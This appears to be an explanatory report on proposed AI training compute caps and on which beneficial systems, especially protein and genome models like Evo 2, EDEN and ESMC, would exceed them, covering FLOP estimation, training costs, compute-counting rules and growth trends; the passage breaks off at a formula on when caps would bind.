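# Which beneficial AI systems would fall above proposed training compute caps

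## Training compute and the caps that have been proposed

A training compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps since 2023, and in September 2026 two members of the United States Congress introduced a bill that contains a temporary one. They worry that developers might build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so limiting the size of a training run roughly limits what the model can do.

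The people who propose caps also promise to keep useful AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects AI tools to revolutionise medicine and speed up science with a cap in place. Whether such promises hold depends largely on whether useful systems, such as a weather model or the chatbot on a doctor's phone, took more arithmetic steps to train than a cap would allow.

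### Counting the computation

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers use a similar term, FLOP/s, for speed, meaning operations per second. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation, so 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times as much as 10^24.

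There is a rule of thumb for language models. A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters), and it learns from text that software has cut into tokens, short words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. That makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. Hence:

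C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a smallish model with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

To reach 10^24 a developer would need something more like 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens.

Many companies keep N and D secret, so estimators calculate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the fraction of its top speed that a chip sustains. Scher and colleagues do this for 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. At 50% utilisation, using a fast 8-bit number format, the 16 chips take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

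Pre-training is the first stage of training and traditionally the largest. During it, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Post-training then adapts this base model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it replies, for instance by training it on worked examples or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with much less compute. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks it something.

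### What advocates mean by tool AI

"Tool AI" is the usual name for the systems a cap is meant to allow. Aguirre defines it in contrast to artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for a system that is strong in three properties: autonomy, or the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision; generality, or competence at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for; and intelligence, or expert-level performance at whatever it does best. Tool AI may be extremely capable as long as it isn't strong in all three and its makers build it to be controllable in proportion to its power.

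One of Aguirre's examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which performs at expert level but does only one job. Another is a self-driving car, which acts by itself but only drives. A third is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is general, but Aguirre rates it as weak in both autonomy and intelligence.

This definition doesn't mention computation. A very narrow model trained on a huge amount of data would still be a tool in Aguirre's sense, but his cap would forbid it because it applies to every model. And if someone finds a way to make a general and autonomous system with little compute, the cap would allow it even though it isn't a tool. Aguirre more or less concedes this. He treats compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, and he uses compute because outsiders can measure and verify it. Any trouble for beneficial AI would come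 from cases where the definition and the cap give different results.

### The proposed caps

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an early cap in a draft treaty, under which states would ban the development of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The draft accompanies the pair's policy paper *Taking Control*, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) dates to 31 October 2023. Miotti and Wasil expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to build dangerous systems, so their draft requires the treaty's members to meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold.

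In March 2025, Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, proposed a cap a thousand times higher. In *How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of his essay, he asks governments for a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the computation that goes into any model's output. He pairs it with a speed limit on inference of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would report models from 10^25 FLOP upward. He noted that 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system, so his cap would have stopped no model that existed at the time. He also says he would endorse *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan in which all frontier development goes through a single international body, though he thinks it would take more political will.

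The strictest detailed proposal is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and his co-authors on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. The agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold"). Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") and 10^24 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would also check that the developer uses only approved techniques. Runs below 10^22 would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models, and the body that runs the agreement could grant exceptions for particular activities, such as medical technology. MIRI's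 *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, keeps all these numbers.

The two caps differ by a factor of a thousand more because they serve different purposes than because their proposers read the evidence differently. Aguirre treats his as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Below it, he relies on legal liability, safety standards and licensing to deal with AGI, since he thinks a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent AGI that could cause serious disruption. MIRI has less faith in regulators' ability to manage powerful systems. It wants the whole field to stop well short of danger, and it would also ban research into better algorithms.

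The only compute threshold that has reached a legislature falls between them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill's permanent ban depends on capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence by what a system can do or could easily be modified to do. The compute threshold applies to a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and a new secretary would adjust that figure every year.

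During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* explains that the only exceptions would be to remove dangerous capabilities or to disable the system. The pause has no fixed end date and would last until the new department had its staff and safety rules. Both versions of the bill went to committee, and neither has become law. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, the United States would have a cap of 10^25 during the pause, ten times MIRI's level and a hundredth of Aguirre's.

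Several other numbers in the news are reporting thresholds rather than caps. A developer who crosses one takes on duties but may still train the model.

- At 10^23 FLOP, European Commission guidelines presume that a model which generates text or images is "general-purpose", which brings documentation duties.
- At 10^25, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds*, the European Union's AI Act classes a model as carrying systemic risk and asks for risk evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports.
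- At 10^26, a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to register their models with the government.

The European threshold and the Sanders–Casar threshold are easy to confuse because both are set at 10^25. A company that trains a model of that size in Europe today must complete paperwork, while the Sanders–Casar pause would make the same training run illegal in the United States.

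### Why MIRI chose 10^24

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's main argument for limiting compute is that a developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run in advance, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the figure. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can tell what a model can do until someone has trained it, which is too late if the model is dangerous.

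The argument for this particular number is much looser, as MIRI acknowledges. The stated goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. On how high a cap would be too high, MIRI writes, "Unfortunately, nobody knows." It is also unknown how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself.

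Scaling laws are measured relationships between the compute used in a training run and the model's error at predicting text. Companies use them to forecast a large model's performance from small experiments, but MIRI gives two reasons why they can't settle where to set a compute cap. First, prediction error means little unless someone can tie it to real-world abilities, which is notoriously difficult. Second, the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its own threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, won't be enough for a superintelligence.

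The proposed cap is low because MIRI thinks setting it too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low. MIRI argues that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake, even with almost no idea how far away it is. In late 2025, MIRI also suspected that the leading models were close to some of the capabilities it worries about. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out substantial help to novices in making biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

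A cap that looks severe against current models gets looser while governments negotiate, unless someone lowers it. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the draft, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a 10^24 FLOP run could produce what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. That is more than developers used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), a Chinese and an American model that MIRI describes as near the frontier of 2025. MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster still.

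Ease of enforcement favors a higher cap, since inspectors will notice a run on 100,000 chips much sooner than a run on 1,000. MIRI considered this and gave it little weight. The lower threshold, 10^22, is set high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

By MIRI's own account, the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that matters to it, and the cap would have forbidden anyone to train them all the same. The 10^24 line is thus a guess at where danger starts with a wide safety margin taken off, and nobody can say how wide. Any beneficial system inside the margin is lost for the sake of caution. Scher and colleagues accept that cost openly and list forgone beneficial capabilities first among the downsides of their plan. One can reject the trade, but it would be unfair to say that they overlooked it. (Aguirre's number is no more exact. He allows that a larger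 or smaller one might be justified as people learn more about how capability grows with compute.)

### What a run at the cap costs

MIRI puts the price of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. The estimate takes three inputs besides the size of the run:

price = [C ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)] × hourly rent per chip

The part in square brackets is the number of chip-hours (there are 3,600 seconds in an hour). Scher and colleagues used October 2025 rental prices from the cloud company CoreWeave for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, and assumed 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. The calculation is easier to check with the H100. Its speed is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about double that in 8-bit, so at 50% utilisation in 8-bit it performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes about 281,000 chip-hours, which would cost a million dollars at a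 rent of $3.56 per chip-hour.

Scher and colleagues call this combination of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation realistic but optimistic. Less favourable conditions raise the cost quickly, even at the same hourly rent. In the table below, the 30% utilisation and the doubling for trial runs are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumptions for a 10^24 FLOP run | H100-hours | Price at $3.56 an hour |
|---|---|---|
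| 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation | 281,000 | $1.0 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation | 561,000 | $2.0 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation | 935,000 | $3.3 million |
| As above, plus the same again for trial runs and failed runs | 1,870,000 | $6.7 million |

Cost estimates of "a million" and "high single-digit millions" may well refer to the same model. The lower estimate covers the final run on well-tuned hardware, while the higher one covers something closer to the whole project, though still not salaries. The lower estimate matters more for the cap. MIRI's draft counts operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic makes the largest legal run cheaper without making it larger.

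A start-up or a well-funded research institute could afford a run at MIRI's limit, even at $6.7 million. Access to chips is a tighter constraint than money. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored is 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to what a well-funded university lab owns. A lab with that many chips would need those two years of continuous running to reach 10^24. At the same rates, a run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 costs between $1 billion and $6.7 billion, which only very large companies and governments could pay.

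### The lines against some known models

The well-known general language models of recent years exceed MIRI's cap, some of them narrowly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art of August 2025, exceeds it by a factor of three. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 as of mid-2025. MIRI counts about 30 above 10^25 for the same year and names GPT-4 as the first. Every model in the table is well below Aguirre's cap, and GPT-4 is below it by a factor of at least 20.

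All the model figures are estimates. Scher and colleagues use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, and they caution that only some models have confident estimates because public data is lacking. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, and the range in the table reflects outsiders' uncertainty about it. The first model in the table is the worked example above.

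| Training compute (FLOP) | Line or model | What the line does, or where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil's Danger Threshold | Safeguards and regulation |
| 10^22 | MIRI's Monitored Threshold | Approval and inspection |
| 4.8 × 10^22 | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × N × D |
| 10^23 | MIRI's post-training line | Ban on larger post-training runs |
| 10^23 | EU line for general-purpose models | Documentation duties |
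| **10^24** | **MIRI's Strict Threshold**; Miotti and Wasil's Moratorium Threshold | **Ban** |
| about 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | Estimate, Scher and colleagues |
| about 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | Estimate, MIRI |
| about 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | Estimate, MIRI |
| 10^25 | Sanders–Casar bill | Temporary ban, if Congress passes it |
| 10^25 | EU line for systemic risk; Aguirre's reporting line | Reports and further duties |
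| about 2–5 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | Estimate, EA Crux Project |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023 (rescinded) | Registration |
| **10^27** | **Aguirre's cap** | **Ban** |

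## What counts toward a model's training compute

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates the compute of one training run, but a finished model often depends on more than one. Its developer may have started from someone else's model or used training text generated by another model. A cap therefore needs to specify which compute counts, because that choice can move a model from under the limit to far above it.

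Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that compute thresholds are practical only with clear accounting standards. They want standards that are hard to game, that don't discourage safety work, and that companies and countries can apply consistently. The existing proposals count in three different ways:

- A **per-run rule** looks at each training run by itself. MIRI's draft agreement works this way.
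- A **lineage rule** adds up all the training behind a model's parameters, including that of any base model, plus the compute that went into making its training data. The European Commission uses a version of this for its 10^25 threshold.
- A **causal-graph rule** counts every computation that could have affected the result, including the training of other models. This is Aguirre's rule.

In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines a network's training compute as the total FLOP in its "compute causal graph." The graph of an output, here the network, is the set of all digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason not to assume a connection. The graph extends back through any AI-made material and stops where a human has significantly changed it.

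### Repeated passes and failed runs

All three rules count repeated passes over the same data, because D in the formula is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Training on a small dataset can therefore still use a lot of compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting each token once would give about 10^21 FLOP, which is below even MIRI's Monitored Threshold.

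The number format can also affect the count. The Commission counts every operation equally, while the draft by Scher and colleagues converts operations to 16-bit equivalents. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, as in that draft's chip ratings, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24 and is over MIRI's cap.

Failed experiments mostly don't count. The European Commission excludes compute that improved a model only by teaching its developers something, such as compute used for exploratory research. Aguirre excludes trial models that people discard on their own judgment, but his wording seems to include automatic searches. If software trains a hundred versions and selects the best, all hundred would count because each could have changed the outcome, whereas only the chosen version would count if an engineer made the selection. Scher and colleagues count a large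 search over training settings as a training run in its own right if it updates a model's parameters.

Leaving out failed runs makes a cap harder to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cloud customer's total compute use is an upper limit on the size of any single job. A lab that has used less than 10^24 FLOP in total on a provider's chips can't have broken a 10^24 FLOP cap there, so nobody needs to inspect its code. If the lab has used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, someone has to find out how much went to each run.

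The Commission also excludes from training compute any evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If these counted, a developer near a threshold could stay below it by testing less.

### Base models and fine-tuning

Suppose a clinic starts with DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and fine-tunes it on its own records with another 5 × 10^21 FLOP. A per-run rule counts only the fine-tuning. A lineage or causal-graph rule also counts the original training, for a total of just over 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about three times MIRI's cap, which the clinic would exceed before doing any training of its own. Aguirre's cap would allow the model under any of these rules.

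Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Scaling laws are based on it, fine-tuning usually adds little to the total, and it is impractical to measure again each time a downstream company adapts a model. They mention one exception to the second reason, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. That reason may also become less true over time, since the European Commission expects developers to use more compute to modify models.

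MIRI's separate 10^23 limit for existing models solves the clinic's problem because it doesn't count the compute used to train the base model. Scher and colleagues justify the limit on the grounds that many models already above 10^24 are freely downloadable, so governments can't stop people from using them but can stop them from making large modifications. The clinic's run would be legal and small enough not to need approval.

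The Commission sets a relative cutoff instead. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. The Commission prefers a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is 10^24 FLOP, ten times what MIRI would allow.

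### Teachers and AI-written training data

The rules differ most over distillation. Under the per-run rule, only the small model's training counts. The European Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, the teacher, but it counts the compute the teacher uses to write the training text, unless that text is publicly available. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

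Writing the text can take more compute than training on it. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, against 6 for learning from one. If the student reads each token once, then:

(compute to write the text) ÷ (compute to train the student) = teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters)

With a teacher forty times the student's size, the writing takes about thirteen times as much compute as the student's training.

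Aguirre also counts the teacher's full training compute toward each student, even when several students share a teacher. That makes sense if compute is meant to indicate capability, because each student benefits from everything the teacher learned. It also closes a loophole, since much of the ability of today's small assistants comes from larger teachers. A student can therefore exceed Aguirre's cap even when each of its teachers is under it. For example, a student that learns from two models of 6 × 10^26 FLOP each has a total of at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

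Deciding where to stop counting is difficult. Language models now write a lot of the text on the public internet, and on a strict reading their training compute belongs to the causal graph of any model that learns from it. Nobody could calculate that total. The Commission exempts public AI-written data partly because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. Aguirre stops counting at a significant change by a human, but he doesn't say how much editing is significant, or what happens when people have edited only some of the text. He presents his definition as a "ground truth" and accepts that a working rule would need approximations.

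### Simulation, combined systems and search

Some scientific models learn from the output of conventional simulations, which are programs that solve the equations of physics without using AI. MIRI's per-run rule doesn't count the compute used for these simulations, because they don't adjust an AI's parameters, but Aguirre's causal-graph rule counts it as part of preparing the data. A supercomputer that sustains 10^18 operations per second performs 10^24 in under twelve days, so a modest simulation project would use up a 10^24 cap if the causal-graph rule applied to that cap. Reaching 10^27 would take the same machine about 32 years. The Commission's guidelines are less clear. Their general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but their guidance on synthetic data concerns data generated by neural networks, and public data is exempt.

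Many products combine several models, for instance a chatbot that calls on a separate model to predict a protein's shape. MIRI's draft would apply its limit to each model's training separately, so ten models each trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP could legally work together. The European Commission adds up the compute of models whose parameters a developer has merged into one. Aguirre also defines "output compute", which includes the training of every network that contributes to an answer, whether merged or not. It is unclear whether his cap applies to this total, because the main text of his essay limits the computation that goes into any output, while the example in his appendix applies the 10^27 limit to training compute.

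In search at the time of use, a finished model generates many candidate answers and keeps the best. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so it isn't training under MIRI's draft. The Commission's definition, which covers only work done before deployment, also excludes it. Output compute includes search, but search adds little compared with training a large model. At Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, one answer would need almost four months of uninterrupted search to reach 10^27 FLOP. If a developer then trains a model on the resulting answers, the search compute counts as data generation under both the lineage and the causal-graph rules.

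### One small model under each rule

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A teacher model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP generated all of the training text. The teacher has 400 billion parameters, so generating the text took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | MIRI's cap, 10^24 | Aguirre's cap, 10^27 |
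|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | 3 × 10^23 | Under | Under |
| Lineage, Commission's method, text kept private | 4.3 × 10^24 | **Over** | Under |
| Lineage, Commission's method, text public | 3 × 10^23 | Under | Under |
| Causal graph | 5.4 × 10^25 | **Over** | Under |

Each proposal would allow the model under its own counting rule and cap. Under MIRI's draft, the company would still need the inspectors' approval because the training run uses more than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see all the training data and would require approval for some techniques, including ways of generating data. Inspectors could therefore refuse the run because of the teacher model, even though the teacher's compute doesn't count toward the cap.

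The two lineage rows differ only in whether the company publishes its training text. If MIRI's cap used the Commission's counting method, publishing the dataset would make an illegal model legal without changing the model. The amount of generated text the company discards also matters. If the teacher model had written ten versions of every passage and the company had kept one, generating the text alone would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

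The causal-graph total is about 180 times the per-run total, and almost all of it comes from the teacher. A spam filter with a million parameters would count as at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on examples generated by this teacher. With a 10^24 cap, Aguirre's rule would therefore ban new models of any size that are trained on the output of a large modern language model. With a 10^27 cap, the rule would make no difference to this company, because its total is about one-eighteenth of the cap.

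### How far off the estimates are

Even with an agreed rule for what counts, outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute. According to its *Estimation* guide, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's size and data, and otherwise estimates it from the chips used. It includes the compute of any base model, so its totals are closer to a lineage count than to a per-run count. Epoch grades each estimate as confident, likely or speculative, and expects the true value to be within a factor of about 3, 10 or 31, respectively, 90% of the time. The table shows which estimates are too uncertain to establish whether a model is over a cap.

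| Epoch's grade | Margin | Undecided around 10^24 | Undecided around 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^23 to 10^25 | 10^26 to 10^28 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^28 |

DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, is right at the edge of the undecided range around MIRI's cap even if its estimate deserves the best grade. Epoch calls its GPT-4 estimate speculative, because it rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Taken literally, a speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 allows anything from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. The lower end is under MIRI's cap, which hardly anyone would believe of GPT-4. (The grade describes the least certain of three figures, which are compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be better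 than its label.)

These margins come from small gaps in what developers publish. Large training runs typically use 30–50% of their chips' top speed, and not knowing the exact figure can alone throw an estimate off by a factor of up to 1.7. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives two estimates for DNABERT, a model of DNA sequences: 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP based on the chips used, and 8.1 × 10^19 based on counting operations. Both are thousands of times below MIRI's cap, so the difference doesn't affect whether DNABERT exceeds it. Missing data is a more serious problem. As of June 2025, only 147 of the 368 biology models in Epoch's dataset had a compute estimate.

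Models near a compute threshold are often hard to classify. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch found at least 201 models above the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it.

Developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders do, and the European Commission expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a developer would have to plan for at most about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP to be sure of staying under 10^24 FLOP.

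## Protein and genome models

AlphaFold, one of Aguirre's examples of the AI he wants to keep, is below both caps, as are nearly all other models biologists use. The clear exceptions are two large DNA models, Evo 2 and EDEN. Each took about twice as much computation as MIRI's draft would allow, but less than 1/400 of Aguirre's cap. Their developers also trained smaller versions, which give some idea of what the computation above 10^24 FLOP added.

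### Two families of model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. Their order largely determines how the chain folds and therefore what the protein does. DNA, which carries the instructions for making proteins, is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides. Biologists write both as text, and decades of sequencing have produced a great deal of it.

Specialised predictors turn a sequence into one kind of answer, often a three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold 2 starts from a multiple sequence alignment, which software makes by finding related proteins in many species and lining them up. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Latent Space's *ESM*, the introduction to a podcast interview, calls this the key insight behind AlphaFold 2 but also a weakness, because antibodies mutate too fast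 to leave useful alignments. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Newer systems, including the open Boltz models, make similar predictions.

Sequence models learn the way language models do. ESM, a series now developed at the non-profit Biohub, learns to fill in amino acids that have been hidden in natural proteins. ProGen, from the company Profluent, learns to predict the next amino acid, while Evo 2 and EDEN predict the next nucleotide in a stretch of DNA. The models aren't given labels for what each sequence does, but evolution tends to discard proteins that don't work, so a model that predicts well has learned something about which sequences work. Researchers use these models to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to write new sequences.

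The families overlap. Biohub's structure predictor, ESMFold2, is a specialised model built on a sequence model, ESMC, whose parameters stay fixed while ESMFold2 trains.

### Training compute of the largest models

Evo 2 came out in February 2025. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a version with 40 billion parameters that trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, each of which counts as one token. EDEN followed in January 2026. Its largest version has 28 billion parameters and trained on 9.7 trillion nucleotides, according to Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*. The 6 × N × D rule gives:

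Evo 2 40B: 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

EDEN-28B: 6 × (28 × 10^9) × (9.7 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Munsamy and colleagues report 1.95 × 10^24 for EDEN, a fifth more than the rule gives. The rule leaves out some of the computation used to compare each token with earlier ones in the model's window. It also ignores padding, the blank tokens that fill out short sequences. Either omission might explain the gap, and EDEN is over MIRI's cap on both figures. The rule is rougher for Evo 2, whose unusual design mixes several kinds of operation, but the estimate would have to be more than double the true figure for Evo 2 to fall under the cap.

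Basecamp Research (2026), the company behind EDEN, described the model in a press release as "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models." If the usual estimates of GPT-4's training compute (2–5 × 10^25 FLOP) are right, the comparison is wrong, because GPT-4 used at least ten times as much compute as EDEN. EDEN's training compute is much closer to DeepSeek-V3's. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would exceed the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while EDEN is at a fifth of it.

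ESMC is much smaller. Biohub's model card, *ESMC-6B-hf*, gives 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, which has 6 billion parameters. That is under a quarter of MIRI's cap. The smallest version, with 300 million parameters, took 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP. Biohub deliberately trained the small versions for longer than their size called for, so that other people could run a good model cheaply on their own machines. All three versions are above 10^22 FLOP, so they would have needed approval from inspectors under MIRI's draft.

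ESMC's total includes repeated passes over the data. Applying the rule in reverse implies that the 6-billion-parameter version processed about 6.6 trillion tokens. Biohub (2026) gives the size of the training set as about 2.8 billion protein sequences in its release announcement. That is about 2,350 tokens per sequence, but most proteins are only a few hundred amino acids long, so the model must have seen much of its data several times.

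A lineage count for ESMFold2 adds the predictor's own training compute to the 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP used to train ESMC. The predictor's training would have to use more than 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP to bring the total above 10^24, and MIRI's per-run rule would count the two runs separately anyway. Aguirre's rule would also count AlphaFold 2's training compute, because some of the training structures were AlphaFold 2 predictions, according to Latent Space. This makes no practical difference with a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

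Two protein models have far more parameters than Evo 2. ESM3, an earlier model from the team behind ESMC, has a version with 98 billion parameters, and *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) lists xTrimoPGLM at 100 billion. Training a model of that size on about 1.7 trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP. That is probably more tokens than Biohub's whole collection of sequences contains, so whether such a model is over MIRI's cap depends on how often its developers repeated their data. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey of biology models, the largest reported runs used around 10^24 FLOP, so neither model is likely to be far over the cap.

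Epoch AI finds that the leading specialised predictors took about a tenth as much training compute as the leading sequence models. Applying that ratio to Evo 2 would put the largest specialised predictors somewhere around 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion nucleotides | **2.2 × 10^24**, by the rule | Size and data: Brixi and colleagues |
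| EDEN-28B | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion nucleotides | **1.95 × 10^24**, reported | Munsamy and colleagues |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | Protein sequences | Over 10^24 if above 1.7 trillion tokens | Size: Serrano and colleagues |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | 2.8 billion proteins | 2.37 × 10^23, reported | Biohub |
| Leading specialised predictors | Varies | Structures and alignments, among others | About 2 × 10^23, inferred | Tenfold gap: Epoch AI |
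| Evo 2 7B | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion nucleotides | 1.0 × 10^23, by the rule | Size and data: Brixi and colleagues |
| ESMC 600M | 600 million | As ESMC 6B | 2.17 × 10^22, reported | Biohub |
| ESMC 300M | 300 million | As ESMC 6B | 1.26 × 10^22, reported | Biohub |

### When growth would reach the caps

Even if today's biology models fall below a cap, next year's could exceed it. To measure how fast their training compute is growing, Epoch AI took a dataset of 361 biology models, 163 of which had compute estimates, and split them into the same two families. Within each family, it kept only the models that ranked in the top four by training compute at release, which left 18 sequence models and 17 specialised ones. It then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, allowing each line to bend once.

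Growth in compute has slowed for both sequence models and specialised models. For sequence models, the slowdown began in May 2021, and compute has since grown by a factor of 3.7 a year (interval 2.0 to 6.0). For specialised models, it began in May 2022, and compute has since grown by a factor of 2.2 a year (1.1 to 7.4). In their announcement of the expanded dataset, Epoch's Villalobos and Atanasov likewise describe rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards.

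These estimates are uncertain because each family has only 17 or 18 data points. When Epoch AI used the top ten models instead of the top four, the growth rates changed to 2.7 and 4.3, and the interval for specialised models ran from 0.3 (shrinking by more than two-thirds each year) to 22. A line with a bend fits better than one without, but the intervals around that improvement include zero for both families, so there may be no bend at all.

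If one takes the trend at face value anyway, the time until a cap binds is:

years = log(cap ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

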